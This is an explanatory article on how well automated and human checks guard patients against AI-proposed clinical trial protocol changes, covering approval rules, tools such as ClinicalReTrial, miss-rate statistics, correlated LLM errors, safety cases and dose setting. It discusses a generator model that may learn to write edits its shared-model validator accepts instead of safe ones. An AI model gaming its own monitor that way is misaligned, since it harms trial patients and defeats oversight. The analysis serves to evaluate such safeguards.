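# Safety checks on AI-proposed clinical trial designs: what they can and cannot guarantee for patients

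## How trial protocols are approved and where AI proposes changes

A clinical trial protocol specifies how researchers will test a treatment on people, including the drug and dose, which patients may enter, the outcomes to measure, the tests that track patients' health, and the final analysis. Companies and university groups have recently built AI systems that write parts of these documents. Some newer systems also propose changes to existing protocols, such as a higher dose, a wider age range or the removal of an exclusion criterion. Such changes can speed up a trial but can also harm the people in it, so some developers add an automated screen that accepts or rejects each change before a person sees it. How much the screen protects patients depends on how it works and on the other checks between a proposed change and the first dose.

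### What a protocol contains

A typical protocol is 50 to 150 pages long, sometimes more, and takes three to six months or longer to prepare. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and industry agree on rules, sets the common standard for its contents. ICH (2025) adopted the current version of its good clinical practice guideline, E6(R3), in January 2025 and added a second annex in June 2026. The topics in the guideline's appendix on protocols include trial design, participant screening, safety and efficacy assessment, and data handling, according to *ICH adopts E6(R3) guideline on good clinical practice*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. A separate ICH template, *Clinical Electronic Structured Harmonised Protocol (CeSHarP) M11 Template*, gives protocols a shared electronic structure, which makes them easier for software to read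 and edit.

The eligibility criteria are the inclusion and exclusion rules that decide who may enter a trial. Many exclusions protect patients. For example, a trial of a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys will usually exclude patients whose kidneys work poorly, because the drug would build up in their blood. Parts of a protocol depend on each other, so changing one can make several others unsafe. If the sponsor admits patients with poor kidney function, the dose may be too high for them, and a monthly blood test may come too late to catch the harm.

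US regulations divide the testing of a new drug into three phases, which usually run in order but may overlap (*Phases of an investigation*, in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations). Phase 1 is the first use of the drug in humans. Researchers give it to patients or healthy volunteers and monitor them closely to learn how the body processes the drug and which side effects appear as the dose increases. In phase 2, researchers look for signs that the drug works against the disease, in a group that the regulations put at no more than several hundred people. Phase 3 trials usually enroll several hundred to several thousand people and supply the evidence regulators use to weigh benefit against risk. Phase 4 studies take place after approval, when doctors already prescribe the drug, and can reveal harms that are rarer or slower to appear.

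The same edit therefore carries different risks at different phases. Dropping a heart-disease exclusion is riskier in phase 1, when almost nobody has taken the drug, than in a phase 4 trial of a drug that a million people have taken.

### Who has to agree

The sponsor is the company, university or public agency that starts the trial and is responsible for it. Its physicians, pharmacologists and statisticians write the protocol and approve it internally before outside bodies review it. Roche's *Clinical trials*, a page on the drug company's own practice, states the general rule that each trial needs approval from national and regional regulators and from local ethics committees or independent review boards. An ethics committee asks whether the study is acceptable, whether participants will get a full account of the benefits and risks, and whether the medical staff are taking proper steps to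 protect them.

In the United States, a sponsor that wants to test a new drug files an investigational new drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The trial may start 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency blocks it with a clinical hold. The depth of the FDA's review varies by phase. In FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the agency explained that it had narrowed its phase 1 review to the safety of the subjects because it did not want to impede innovation so early, and that it would defer to sponsors on phase 1 design. It accepted that some poorly designed studies might go ahead as a result, but considered the danger small because it would still have reviewed their safety. A phase 1 trial can therefore clear the FDA without anyone at the agency having judged its design to be good.

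An amendment is a change to a protocol that these bodies have already reviewed. eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* sets out when a sponsor must file one. In phase 1, sponsors must file for changes that significantly affect subjects' safety. In phases 2 and 3, they must also file for changes in the study's scope or scientific quality. Raising the dose, lengthening exposure and dropping a safety test all require an amendment. The sponsor must send the change to the FDA and get the ethics committee's approval before acting on it, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate hazard. The 30-day wait does not apply to amendments, so they can take effect before the FDA replies.

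An AI-written change to a running US trial would take this faster route, and the ethics committee would be the only outside body that had to approve it in advance. A rewrite of a failed trial would normally be submitted as a new protocol, which can also start without another 30-day wait if the drug's application is still open.

### What AI systems do to protocols today

Most of the AI use that drug companies have publicly acknowledged is in drafting. AstraZeneca has a tool that uses older protocols and consent forms to produce first drafts, mainly for later-stage cancer trials. Borfitz (2025), in *AstraZeneca Scaling Up Use of Generative AI to Help Reach 2030 Ambitions*, reported a conference talk by Vaishali Goyal, a generative AI lead at the company, who said that four out of five writers found the tool useful for the protocol's summary section. *Accelerate clinical trial start-up*, a 2026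 brochure from the consulting firm Deloitte, described an AstraZeneca drafting tool that Deloitte had built on Anthropic's Claude models. According to the brochure, AstraZeneca has used the tool to develop two protocols for new studies, plans six more, and has saved its clinical scientists and medical writers about half their time. The count of two protocols is a specific claim about use. The time saving and the description of the drafts as "clinically coherent and scientifically accurate" are claims by the tool's supplier, which doesn't explain how it assessed either.

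Bristol Myers Squibb made two deals of this kind in 2026. Faro (2026), a software company, announced that Bristol Myers would standardize on its platform, where AI agents draft protocol sections, check that the parts agree with one another and estimate how much the schedule of visits and tests will burden patients. A senior vice president at Bristol Myers confirms the adoption in the same press release. Faro also claims that early results show the platform can raise the "probability of technical success", but gives no figures. Bristol Myers will also use a "cost optimizer" from Evinova, a business that AstraZeneca launched, to look for more efficient trial designs, according to Fierce Biotech's *Bristol Myers and Evinova pen global development partnership*. Novartis writes in *Smarter decisions at scale* that simulations let it try out what-if changes to a trial and predict their operational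 effects. The companies promote these tools mainly on cost, speed and feasibility.

Some prospective users have begun to test the vendors' claims. CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemics, and PATH, a global health non-profit, invited makers of protocol-drafting tools to apply and received ten proposals. They gave the shortlisted vendors the same outbreak scenario and asked each for a draft protocol, a consent form and one further document. Wairimu (2026), in *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials*, reports that some tools sped up early drafting, but gaps remained that took substantial expert work to fill. CEPI and PATH are now planning a controlled pilot.

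Project Loom, which ran AI agents through a whole mock trial, had similar results. Christoph Hornik, one of its leaders, says in Clinical Leader's *i-Cubed Used End-To-End AI In A Proof-Of-Concept Trial* that the platforms produced the initial protocol documents in hours rather than weeks. But none of them could identify the eligible patients in a set of synthetic health records without intervention, so being able to write eligibility criteria evidently doesn't guarantee being able to apply them.

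Beyond drafting, other tools suggest what the criteria should be. ConcertAI's *A multi-agent AI system integrating real-world data and competitive intelligence* describes agents that compare a draft with competitors' trials and recommend looser limits where the competitors have them. In the company's examples, the minimum count of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight infection, falls from 1,500 to 1,200 per microlitre, and the minimum kidney function falls from 45 to 40 mL per minute. A third change admits patients who can look after themselves but are too ill to work. Two clinical scientists rated the output for 30 cancer trials, and ConcertAI reports 95% agreement between them and the agents. This is decent evidence that the agents read the competing trials correctly, but it doesn't show whether the drug in a given trial is safe for people with fewer neutrophils or weaker kidneys.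 EmulatRx, a system of five agents from researchers at Weill Cornell, instead tests designs on past patients' health records. It needs broader validation before clinical or commercial use, according to Weill Cornell Medicine's *AI Research Team Could Streamline Clinical Trial Design*.

POET, a method from the University of Illinois and the health-services company Optum, writes new eligibility criteria. Das, Kero and colleagues (2026) observe that clinicians remember standard criteria, such as age and common illnesses, but struggle to recall unusual ones. Their system gives a language model the trial's title, disease, drug, main outcome and existing criteria, and asks for ten more. The clinician can steer it by naming a category, such as laboratory values or reproductive status.

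To test the method, the researchers took 1,235 inclusion criteria from 344 trials in ten diseases, hid one at a time, and had the model GPT-4.1 suggest what was missing. A language-model judge scored the first suggestion against the hidden original from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (equivalent). The model averaged 1.39 when given a category to guide it and 0.54 without one. The guided average was only 0.50 for rare criteria, one of the groups where the researchers expect clinicians to need help. Two clinicians scored suggestions for 100 of the criteria and also rated the guided ones higher. The judge matched the clinicians' score on 77% of the 145 ratings where the two agreed.

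A high score in this test means that the suggestion resembles what the original designers wrote. It does not show that patients would be safe, and even the resemblance can mislead. One hidden criterion required a CD4 count, a measure of the immune cells that HIV destroys, below 250 per cubic millimetre. POET's best match required a count above 100. The wording is similar, but the original selects people with badly weakened immunity, while POET's version excludes those with the weakest immunity and admits people with normal counts. The experiment tested only inclusion criteria, so it does not show how well the method would handle exclusion criteria, which include many of the rules that protect patients.

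### How ClinicalReTrial rewrites a failed trial

*ClinicalReTrial* (Xing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that redesigns failed trials, changing the dose, outcomes and eligibility criteria together. The system works in a loop of four steps. First, an agent named the Analyzer receives the protocol and the reason the trial failed (too few patients, harm to patients, or no effect), and marks items to keep, modify, delete or add. Next, the Generator writes several versions of each edit. The Safety Validator then screens them for unsafe dose changes, shifts in the patient population and contraindications. It is a language-model judge, a language model that decides whether a proposed change is acceptable. When it identifies missing information, it searches a drug database, a disease database and abstracts of medical papers. Finally, the Evaluator combines the edits that pass into complete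 protocols and scores each one with a success predictor, a model trained on past trials to estimate a protocol's probability of success. The scores guide the next round of edits, and the system selects the protocol with the highest score.

In an invented example, a phase 2 trial of a blood-pressure tablet closed early because it could not recruit enough patients. Its protocol excluded anyone whose kidney function was below 60 mL per minute. The Analyzer classes this rule as a safety exclusion that also keeps many people out, and marks it for modification. The Generator proposes three replacements: exclude patients below 45, exclude those below 30, or exclude only those on dialysis. The Validator looks up the drug, finds that the kidneys clear most of it, and rejects the last two. The Evaluator then builds candidate protocols with and without the 45 limit, combined with other edits that passed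 validation. Predicted success averages 0.58 for protocols with the limit and 0.54 for those without it. The system attributes the 0.04 difference to the edit and keeps the edit for reuse.

No one has yet learned how the tablet affects a patient with a kidney function of 50. The Validator's acceptance means that a language model, using whatever passages it retrieved, identified no sufficient reason for rejection, and the 0.04 is an estimate about the trial.

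The proposed edits also depend on why the trial failed. After a safety failure, the system's prompts call for lower doses and tighter exclusions. After a trial with no effect, they call for a dose 25 to 50% higher, and after poor enrolment they favour making participation easier. In the last two cases, the prompts often push towards more risk. The other agents also have safety instructions, but the Validator has to reject edits that go too far, and it may have many to check. Xing and colleagues ran the system on 60 failed trials with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, at an average cost of about 16 cents a trial. At that price, a sponsor could generate far more edits than its staff could review by hand.

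Xing and colleagues describe ClinicalReTrial as decision support that should not replace expert judgment. They say that before real-world use, qualified medical professionals must review every change and someone must verify compliance with regulations. They used finished trials for their comparisons with real redesigns, and they call for prospective tests with sponsors before anyone deploys the system.

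### The checks in order

In a US trial, a change that an AI system proposes would go through the following checks before it affects a patient. The third and fourth can come in either order.

1. An automated screen accepts or rejects the edit, using fixed rules, a language-model judge, retrieved drug and disease data, or a mix of these.
2. The sponsor's physicians, pharmacologists and statisticians review the protocol that contains it.
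3. The regulator reviews the protocol for the safety of subjects and, after phase 1, for the quality of the science as well.
4. The ethics committee decides whether the study is acceptable and whether participants will understand the risks.
5. The doctor in charge at each trial site checks every patient against the eligibility criteria and obtains consent.
6. Once dosing starts, site staff report side effects, and the sponsor, often on the advice of an independent monitoring committee, can change the dose, pause the trial or stop it.

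## What a safety check can guarantee

A protocol edit that passes an automated screen has met that screen's standard, but patients may still be in danger. Engineers distinguish between verification, validation and safety assurance. Verification confirms that something meets its stated requirements. Validation assesses whether those requirements, or the model that applies them, suit the purpose. Safety assurance is an argument, backed by evidence, that the risk left after all the checks is acceptable for a stated use.

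### Verification, validation and assurance

In the earlier example of the invented blood-pressure tablet, the proposal was to lower the trial's minimum kidney function from 60 to 45 mL per minute. Suppose the screen has a fixed rule that this limit may not go below 45 if the kidneys clear most of a drug.

Verification checks the edit against the rule. NIST's *Verification*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines the term as confirmation, through objective evidence, "that specified requirements have been fulfilled". The proposed limit of 45 is not below the minimum of 45, so the edit passes. A few lines of code can check this with certainty, as long as someone has correctly recorded how the body clears the drug.

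Validation means checking whether 45 is a sensible limit for this tablet. Suppose the kidneys normally clear 90% of the drug, the liver clears the rest, and the kidneys' clearance falls in proportion to kidney function. At the same dose, a patient with a kidney function of 60 would have about 1.6 times the average blood level of someone with a healthy 100, and a patient at 45 would have about twice that person's level. Many drugs do no harm at twice the usual level, but lithium, which the kidneys also clear, can be toxic at that level. The edit would pass the safety check for either kind of drug, even though the rule could suit one and endanger patients on the other.

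Models need validation too. FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* sets out seven steps, the last of which is to decide whether a model is adequate for its "context of use", the particular job it does. According to a summary by DiMe, a digital-medicine society, the assessment depends on how much weight the model's output carries beside other evidence and how serious a wrong decision would be. The draft may not cover a sponsor's internal screen, but the same reasoning applies. A language-model judge that only flags edits for a pharmacologist needs less supporting evidence than one whose approval nobody reviews.

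Safety assurance concerns how likely the newly eligible patients, those with a kidney function between 45 and 59, are to be harmed and how badly, given the dose, the blood tests and the people who have reviewed the protocol. Passing the rule is one piece of evidence, and it is stronger if someone has validated the rule for this kind of drug.

### What counts as safe

In its standard for medical devices, the international standards body ISO (2019) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm, and residual risk as the risk that remains after every control is in place. Both definitions also apply to a drug trial, where the harm is to the people enrolled.

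Both parts of the definition matter. Suppose the lower kidney limit lets 40 more patients into the trial, and each has a 5% chance of fainting and a 0.5% chance of kidney failure. On average, two of them will faint, and there is a nearly one in five chance that at least one will have kidney failure. Fainting is ten times as likely, but most people would worry more about kidney failure.

Acceptable risk also depends on the expected benefit. Other tablets already treat high blood pressure, so patients with it have little to gain from an experimental one that might cause kidney failure. Doctors and patients might well accept the same chance of kidney failure in a trial for a cancer that usually kills within a year. Healthy volunteers in phase 1 can expect no medical benefit, so a risk that is acceptable for a cancer patient may be too high for them.

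### Three claims that are easy to confuse

After a safety check accepts an edit to a trial design, the check's developer might claim that the edit breaks no rule, that a search found no evidence of harm, or that harm is unlikely. Each claim needs different support, though people often treat them as the same.

"The edit breaks no rule" is a result of verification. It covers only the hazards that someone anticipated and wrote a rule for.

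How much "we found no evidence of harm" means depends on how likely the search was to find such evidence if the edit was unsafe. Suppose one edit in ten is unsafe and the search gives no false alarms. For a drug that doctors have prescribed for 20 years, the databases might contain a warning about 70% of the unsafe edits. A search that finds nothing then lowers the chance that an edit is unsafe from 10% to about 3%. For a drug that only 50 people have taken, the databases might contain a warning about 5% of the unsafe edits, so finding nothing lowers the chance from 10% to only about 9.5%. The blood-pressure tablet is close to the second case, since its earlier trial admitted nobody with a kidney function below 60.

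"Harm is unlikely" is a claim about frequency, so it needs a number, a definition of the harm and a group of patients. Even with direct experience, it takes many patients to support the claim. If 30 people with reduced kidney function take the tablet and none has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5%. The formula behind that figure also applies to screens.

### How many unsafe changes get through

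To measure a screen's miss rate, a developer can give it changes that experts have already judged unsafe and count how many it accepts. Suppose it catches every one. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n changes is (1 − m)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for m gives the 95% upper bound:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A screen with a miss rate above this bound would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. For large n, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

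| Unsafe changes tested, with no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A single miss in 100 raises the bound from 3.0% to about 4.7%.

Xing and colleagues publish three example decisions by ClinicalReTrial's Safety Validator but no miss rate. Even if all three edits had been unsafe and drawn at random, three correct decisions would leave an upper bound of 63% on the miss rate. The examples meet neither condition, because they were chosen to illustrate the use of retrieved evidence and one edit was an extra exclusion that the Validator rejected as too broad. They show that the Validator can make sensible decisions, but not how often it does. In the comparisons with real redesigns, the Validator also accepted some edits that loosened exclusions the human experts had kept, so a perfect score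 on a larger test seems unlikely.

The formula also assumes that the test changes are a random sample of the unsafe changes the screen will be used on. Such a sample is hard to get because someone first has to establish which changes are unsafe. Experts will agree most readily on obvious cases, such as a tenfold dose, and those are probably the easiest for the screen to catch. A good result on them is weak evidence that the screen catches subtler errors. The bound is also looser for types of change that are rare in the test. If 95 of 100 test changes are dose increases and five concern kidney limits, the bound for kidney limits is based on only five cases and is 45%.

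The number of unsafe changes that get through depends on both the screen's miss rate and the number of unsafe changes proposed. If an AI system proposes 1,000 changes and 10% are unsafe, a screen with a 3% miss rate accepts three of the 100 unsafe changes on average, and the chance that it accepts none is only about 5%. If 40% of the proposals are unsafe, the same screen accepts 12 on average. A developer who makes the system propose riskier changes therefore increases the number of unsafe changes that pass, even if the miss rate stays the same.

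Repeated attempts, such as ClinicalReTrial's several versions and rounds, make this worse. If the screen had an independent 3% chance of missing each of five versions of one unsafe idea, at least one would get through 14% of the time. From the second round on, the Generator's prompts also list which of its earlier edits the Validator rated well and which it rejected, and include an instruction to learn from the good ones. The Generator might learn to write safer edits, or only edits that the Validator is more likely to accept.

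Xing and colleagues write that the way their system carries lessons from one trial to the next "cannot bypass clinical constraints", partly because the Validator checks every edit first. This claim depends on the Validator's accuracy. If it misses an unsafe edit, that edit has bypassed the clinical constraints, and the system may then favour similar edits in later trials.

### Adding a second screen

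Adding a second check helps only if it catches unsafe changes that the first one misses. Suppose two screens each miss 10% of unsafe changes. Of 100 unsafe changes, ten get past the first screen. If the second screen's errors are independent of the first's, it catches nine of those ten on average, and 1% of the original changes get through. If both screens miss the same changes, the second catches none of the ten, so 10% still get through and the second screen adds expense and confidence without protecting patients any further.

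In most real pairs of screens, the misses are partly correlated. If both screens have a miss rate m, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share of bad changes that gets past both is m² + r·m(1 − m). With m at 10% and r at 0.5, that share is 5.5%, more than five times the 1% expected if the misses were independent. Screens with different strengths can also let through less than 1%. If one catches every bad dose and the other catches every bad eligibility rule, at least one of them will catch any change with either error.

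Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random guessing. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link between the models. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies, so better models won't necessarily solve the problem.

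This experiment measured which wrong answer the models chose, but for screens, how often they fail on the same case matters more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Forecasts are not accept-or-reject decisions, so the figure doesn't transfer directly. But if two screens each missed 10% of unsafe changes and their misses were correlated that strongly, about 8% of unsafe changes would get past both.

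*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of questions, or about one in 60. With independent errors, that would have happened on about one question in 33,000, even if every model had been wrong half the time. A screen that rejects an edit whenever any model objects would catch more harmful edits than a majority vote, but with 15 models it would probably also reject many harmless ones.

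ClinicalReTrial's Generator and Validator share one underlying model, so an error in that model about a drug could lead the Generator to write a bad edit and the Validator to accept it, unless a retrieved passage corrects the error. Xing and colleagues call the Validator independent. They are more careful about their success predictors, noting that the second, used as a cross-check, takes in the same kinds of trial data as the first.

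The human checks can share errors too. The sponsor's pharmacologist, the regulator and the ethics committee all rely heavily on information the sponsor compiled about the drug. If that information is wrong about how the drug leaves the body, all three may approve the same bad limit on kidney function. A blood test on an enrolled patient can reveal the mistake, because it measures what the drug is doing in that patient.

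To measure how well the stages work together, developers have to run the same unsafe changes through all of them and count how many pass every stage. The formula for a single screen then applies to the whole sequence. To support a claim that at most 1% of unsafe changes get through, developers would need to test about 300 and find that none get through.

### Safety cases

Other industries usually bring such evidence together in a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites a British defence standard that describes a safety case as a reasoned, evidence-backed argument that a system is "acceptably safe" for a particular use and setting. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire, and oil, rail and other industries followed after their own disasters. A safety case has a main claim, an argument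 that breaks it into smaller claims, and evidence for each smaller claim.

England's National Health Service requires an assurance case for its health IT systems, according to *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020). *Artificial intelligence in health care* recommends assurance cases for medical AI, partly because writing one forces developers to state assumptions that reviewers can challenge.

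Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) give a worked example in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, which examines the AI Clinician, a research system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure-raising drugs for patients with sepsis. They defined four hazards, such as giving little or no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure. For each hazard, they recorded the possible harm, how often the hazard came up in hospital records, what they had changed in the model, and what remained uncertain. They retrained the model with a penalty for each hazardous decision. Clinicians made such decisions at 2.2% of the points in the data, and the retrained model recommended them at 1.9%.

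This is useful evidence for a limited claim, and Festor and colleagues call their approach "necessary but not sufficient". The 1.9% is the rate at which the model broke four rules on its own training data, and no patient received the treatments it recommended. The rules are also uncertain, since doctors have no agreed threshold for low blood pressure and may sometimes have had good reasons for the decisions that counted as hazardous.

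According to *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), developers can argue that an AI system is safe because it is incapable of causing harm, because outside controls prevent the harm, or because it can be trusted to behave well without them. A system that rewrites trial protocols is capable of proposing something harmful. A developer who relies on a safety check is therefore making the second argument, which is only as strong as the evidence that the check works.

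For the blood-pressure tablet, the top claim might be: "In this phase 2 trial, patients with a kidney function of 45 to 59 who take the planned dose and have weekly blood tests face at most a 1% chance of serious harm from the tablet, and the expected benefit justifies that risk." The argument for this claim could have four parts.

| Smaller claim | Evidence that would support it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
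| The drug's level in these patients stays within the range that earlier patients tolerated | A small study that measures the level in people with reduced kidney function | Few people and a short period |
| Weekly blood tests reveal a build-up before it does lasting damage | Data on how quickly the drug accumulates and clears | Damage that the tests don't detect |
| These patients' other medicines do not add to the danger | Health records of similar patients and data on drug interactions | Records may omit medicines bought without a prescription |
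| The screen and the reviewers would probably have caught an unsafe limit | Their combined results on a set of unsafe edits | Shared errors |

The screen appears only in the last row. If the screen accepts the edit but nobody has done the study in the first row, most of the argument is missing.

The 1% in the top claim is also hard to support by observation alone, because about 300 patients with a kidney function of 45 to 59 would have to take the tablet without any serious harm. That could be more patients than the whole phase 2 trial enrols, and only some of those enrolled would have weak kidneys. The sponsor therefore has to rely on pharmacology and monitoring, accept a weaker claim, or leave the limit at 60.

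Even Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that they make systems safer, and that organizations adopt them largely because they seem sensible. Safety cases can also become mere paperwork, a danger raised in the review of the 2006 loss of a British military aircraft over Afghanistan. A language model could now write a fluent safety case for any edit in seconds, so reviewers need to examine the evidence behind each claim rather than how complete the document seems.

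### The objection that no medicine is guaranteed safe

A developer might reply that this standard is impossible to meet. Approved medicines and trials carefully designed by experts also injure people, so it seems unfair to demand a guarantee from software.

A safety check can't guarantee that a trial design will cause no harm, but assurance doesn't require that guarantee. ISO states that some risk remains even after manufacturers have reduced it to an acceptable level. Its standard requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the level. For a protocol edit, the equivalent is an upper limit on the risk to specified patients, at a specified dose and with specified monitoring. Unlike a statement that the edit passed a safety check, a limit such as "at most a 1% chance of serious harm" gives reviewers a specific claim that evidence could show to be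 wrong.

The objection has more force for a drug that no human has taken. Any figure a safety case gave for a harm that no one has yet seen would be false precision. Sponsors therefore limit how much damage an error can do by starting with a low dose, giving it to a few people at a time, and raising it only after looking at the results. An edit that raises the starting dose or shortens the wait between patients weakens that protection, even if it breaks no rule and no database contains a warning about the drug.

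## Checking changes to the dose

Software can compare the dose in an edited protocol with the original dose, or with a limit the sponsor has set, and get the same answer every time. This makes the dose the easiest part of a protocol to check automatically. But people have to set the limit, using animal studies, laboratory tests and results from earlier patients. In 2006 and 2016, healthy volunteers in phase 1 trials were severely injured, one of them fatally, at doses that regulators had approved.

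### The first dose in humans

Before anyone has taken a drug, most of what researchers know about its toxicity comes from animals. FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials for Therapeutics* (2005) gives a standard five-step calculation for healthy volunteers.

1. For each animal species, find the highest dose that caused no significant increase in harmful effects compared with a control group. Toxicologists call this the no observed adverse effect level, or NOAEL.
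2. Convert each NOAEL to a human equivalent dose. The usual conversion assumes that equally toxic doses are proportional to body surface area, so researchers divide the dose in mg per kg of body weight by 12.3 for mice, 6.2 for rats, 3.1 for monkeys and 1.8 for dogs.
3. Choose the species that best predicts the effects in humans. If nobody knows which one that is, use the species with the lowest human equivalent dose.
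4. Divide by a safety factor, normally 10.
5. Compare the result with the dose at which the drug should start to work, and consider starting lower if the drug would already be active.

The team testing anle138b, an experimental drug for Parkinson's disease, used this method. The NOAEL was 50 mg/kg a day in rats and 125 mg/kg in monkeys, equivalent to 8.1 and 40.3 mg/kg in humans. The team divided the lower human figure by 10, which gave a starting dose of about 50 mg for a 60 kg person, according to *Safety, tolerability and pharmacokinetics of the oligomer modulator anle138b*.

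A program can repeat this calculation and catch simple mistakes. If someone had skipped the conversion in step 2, the starting dose would have come out at 300 mg. It is harder to check whether a safety factor of 10 is large enough. The FDA recommends a larger one if toxicity rises steeply with dose, if the damage is irreversible or comes without warning signs, if the drug acts on a target that nobody has tested in humans, or if animals are poor models for it. The agency leaves the size of the increase largely to the evaluator's judgment.

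The FDA's calculation also covers only the first dose. An edit that kept the starting dose the same but doubled every later dose would pass a check based on it.

### Starting from the lowest active dose

Another method starts from the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose that is expected to have any biological effect in humans. Sims argues in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)* that it is better to start with the lowest dose researchers think is active than with the highest dose they think is safe.

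Researchers can estimate the MABEL by exposing human cells to the drug and finding the lowest concentration that has an effect. They can also calculate what share of its target molecules the drug would occupy. If C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration at which it occupies half the targets, the share is roughly:

C / (C + K)

If K is 2 units, a concentration of 2 occupies half the targets and a concentration of 0.2 occupies about 9%. The researchers choose an acceptable share and work out which dose would produce it.

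The acceptable share depends on what the drug does. Sims suggests that 90% may be appropriate for a first dose that blocks its target, while less than 10% may be more appropriate for a drug that activates immune cells. An automated check can do the division, but it also needs information about the kind of drug. Sims warns that there is "no simple algorithm" for using the MABEL.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepts both approaches. Under its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human* (2017), healthy volunteers should normally start below the dose at which the drug is pharmacologically active. Sponsors then relate the dose to the MABEL, the active dose or the NOAEL, depending on how uncertain the evidence is. The EMA accepts that a very low starting dose may be inappropriate for seriously ill patients, because it could expose them to risk with little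 chance of benefit.

### Raising the dose

Cancer trials have traditionally used the 3+3 design to raise the dose. Researchers count dose-limiting toxicities, which are side effects severe enough to prevent a dose increase.

1. Treat three patients at the current dose.
2. If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, move up to the next dose.
3. If exactly one does, treat three more patients at the same dose, and move up only if none of the new patients has one.
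4. In all other cases, stop raising the dose.

If p is the true rate of dose-limiting toxicity at some dose, the chance that the trial moves up from it is:

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients has a toxicity. The second is the chance that exactly one of them does and none of the next three does. At a toxicity rate of 40%, the sum is 0.216 + 0.432 × 0.216, or about 31%.

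| True rate of dose-limiting toxicity | Chance that 3+3 moves to a higher dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 60% | 8% |

So when a dose severely harms 40% of patients, the trial still goes on to a higher dose almost a third of the time. It also stops 29% of the time when only 20% of patients have a dose-limiting toxicity, a rate cancer doctors often accept. Three to six patients are too few to tell these rates apart reliably.

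Model-based designs use the results from all doses given so far to fit a curve of toxicity against dose. Many include overdose control, a rule that excludes any dose with too high a chance of excessive toxicity. A common version excludes a dose if there is more than a 25% chance that its true toxicity rate is above 33%.

In a simplified example, suppose researchers begin by treating every toxicity rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and then one of six patients has a dose-limiting toxicity. The 3+3 design would move to the next higher dose. But the chance that the true rate is above 33% is now about 27%, which is too high for the overdose rule to allow even the current dose. A real model would also use results from other doses, and its estimate would depend on its starting assumptions. If researchers begin with a confident but wrong belief that the drug is mild, results from six patients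 may not be enough to correct it.

An AI edit could weaken these protections without changing any dose. Raising the limit in the overdose rule from 25% to 30% would allow the dose in the example. Deleting a dose level can also weaken them. If the planned doses are 10, 20, 40 and 80 mg and an edit removes the 40 mg group, the highest dose is still 80 mg, but the dose now rises from 20 to 80 mg in one step.

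The EMA wants every early protocol to state the largest dose step between groups and a maximum exposure, meaning the amount of drug that reaches the body. It recommends smaller steps if exposure may rise faster than the dose. A program can enforce these limits once the sponsor has written them down. The EMA also considers it inappropriate to search for the maximum tolerated dose in healthy volunteers, so the check should reject any edit that introduces a 3+3 design into such a trial, whatever the doses.

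### The dose rules in ClinicalReTrial's prompts

Xing and colleagues publish the dose instructions that ClinicalReTrial's Generator receives after a safety failure. The strategies include cutting the total daily dose by 25 to 50%, splitting the dose, starting low and building up, and adding days off. Each proposal must reduce the estimated rate of severe toxicity by more than 30% and keep at least 60% of the original dose intensity, the total amount of drug given over a set period.

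In the instructions' example, patients take 100 mg a day for 28 days and 25% suffer severe liver damage. Four earlier proposals are labelled from "excellent" to "bad", and a fifth is labelled "banned". Three new proposals follow, one of which repeats the "excellent" dose. The table compares all seven distinct doses with the two requirements, assuming that toxicity is proportional to the total dose.

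| Proposal | Label in the prompt | 28-day total | Share of original | Keeps at least 60%? | Cuts toxicity by over 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg daily | Excellent | 1,400 mg | 50% | No | Yes |
| 50 mg twice daily | Good | 2,800 mg | 100% | Yes | No |
| 75 mg daily | Moderate | 2,100 mg | 75% | Yes | No |
| 90 mg daily | Bad | 2,520 mg | 90% | Yes | No |
| 100 mg every other day | Banned | 1,400 mg | 50% | No | Yes |
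| 40 mg twice daily | New proposal | 2,240 mg | 80% | Yes | No |
| 50 mg on five days in seven | New proposal | 1,000 mg | 36% | No | Yes |

A daily dose of at least 60 mg and less than 70 mg would meet both requirements, but none of the seven examples is in that range.

Two of the prompt's descriptions are wrong. The prompt describes 50 mg on five days in seven as "71% intensity", which counts the days but not the halved dose. It also bans 100 mg every other day for having the "same cumulative exposure" as the original, but the total is half as large. That is the same total as for 50 mg daily, which the prompt labels excellent. Lower peaks in the blood may be a good reason to prefer 50 mg daily, but the prompt gives a different reason.

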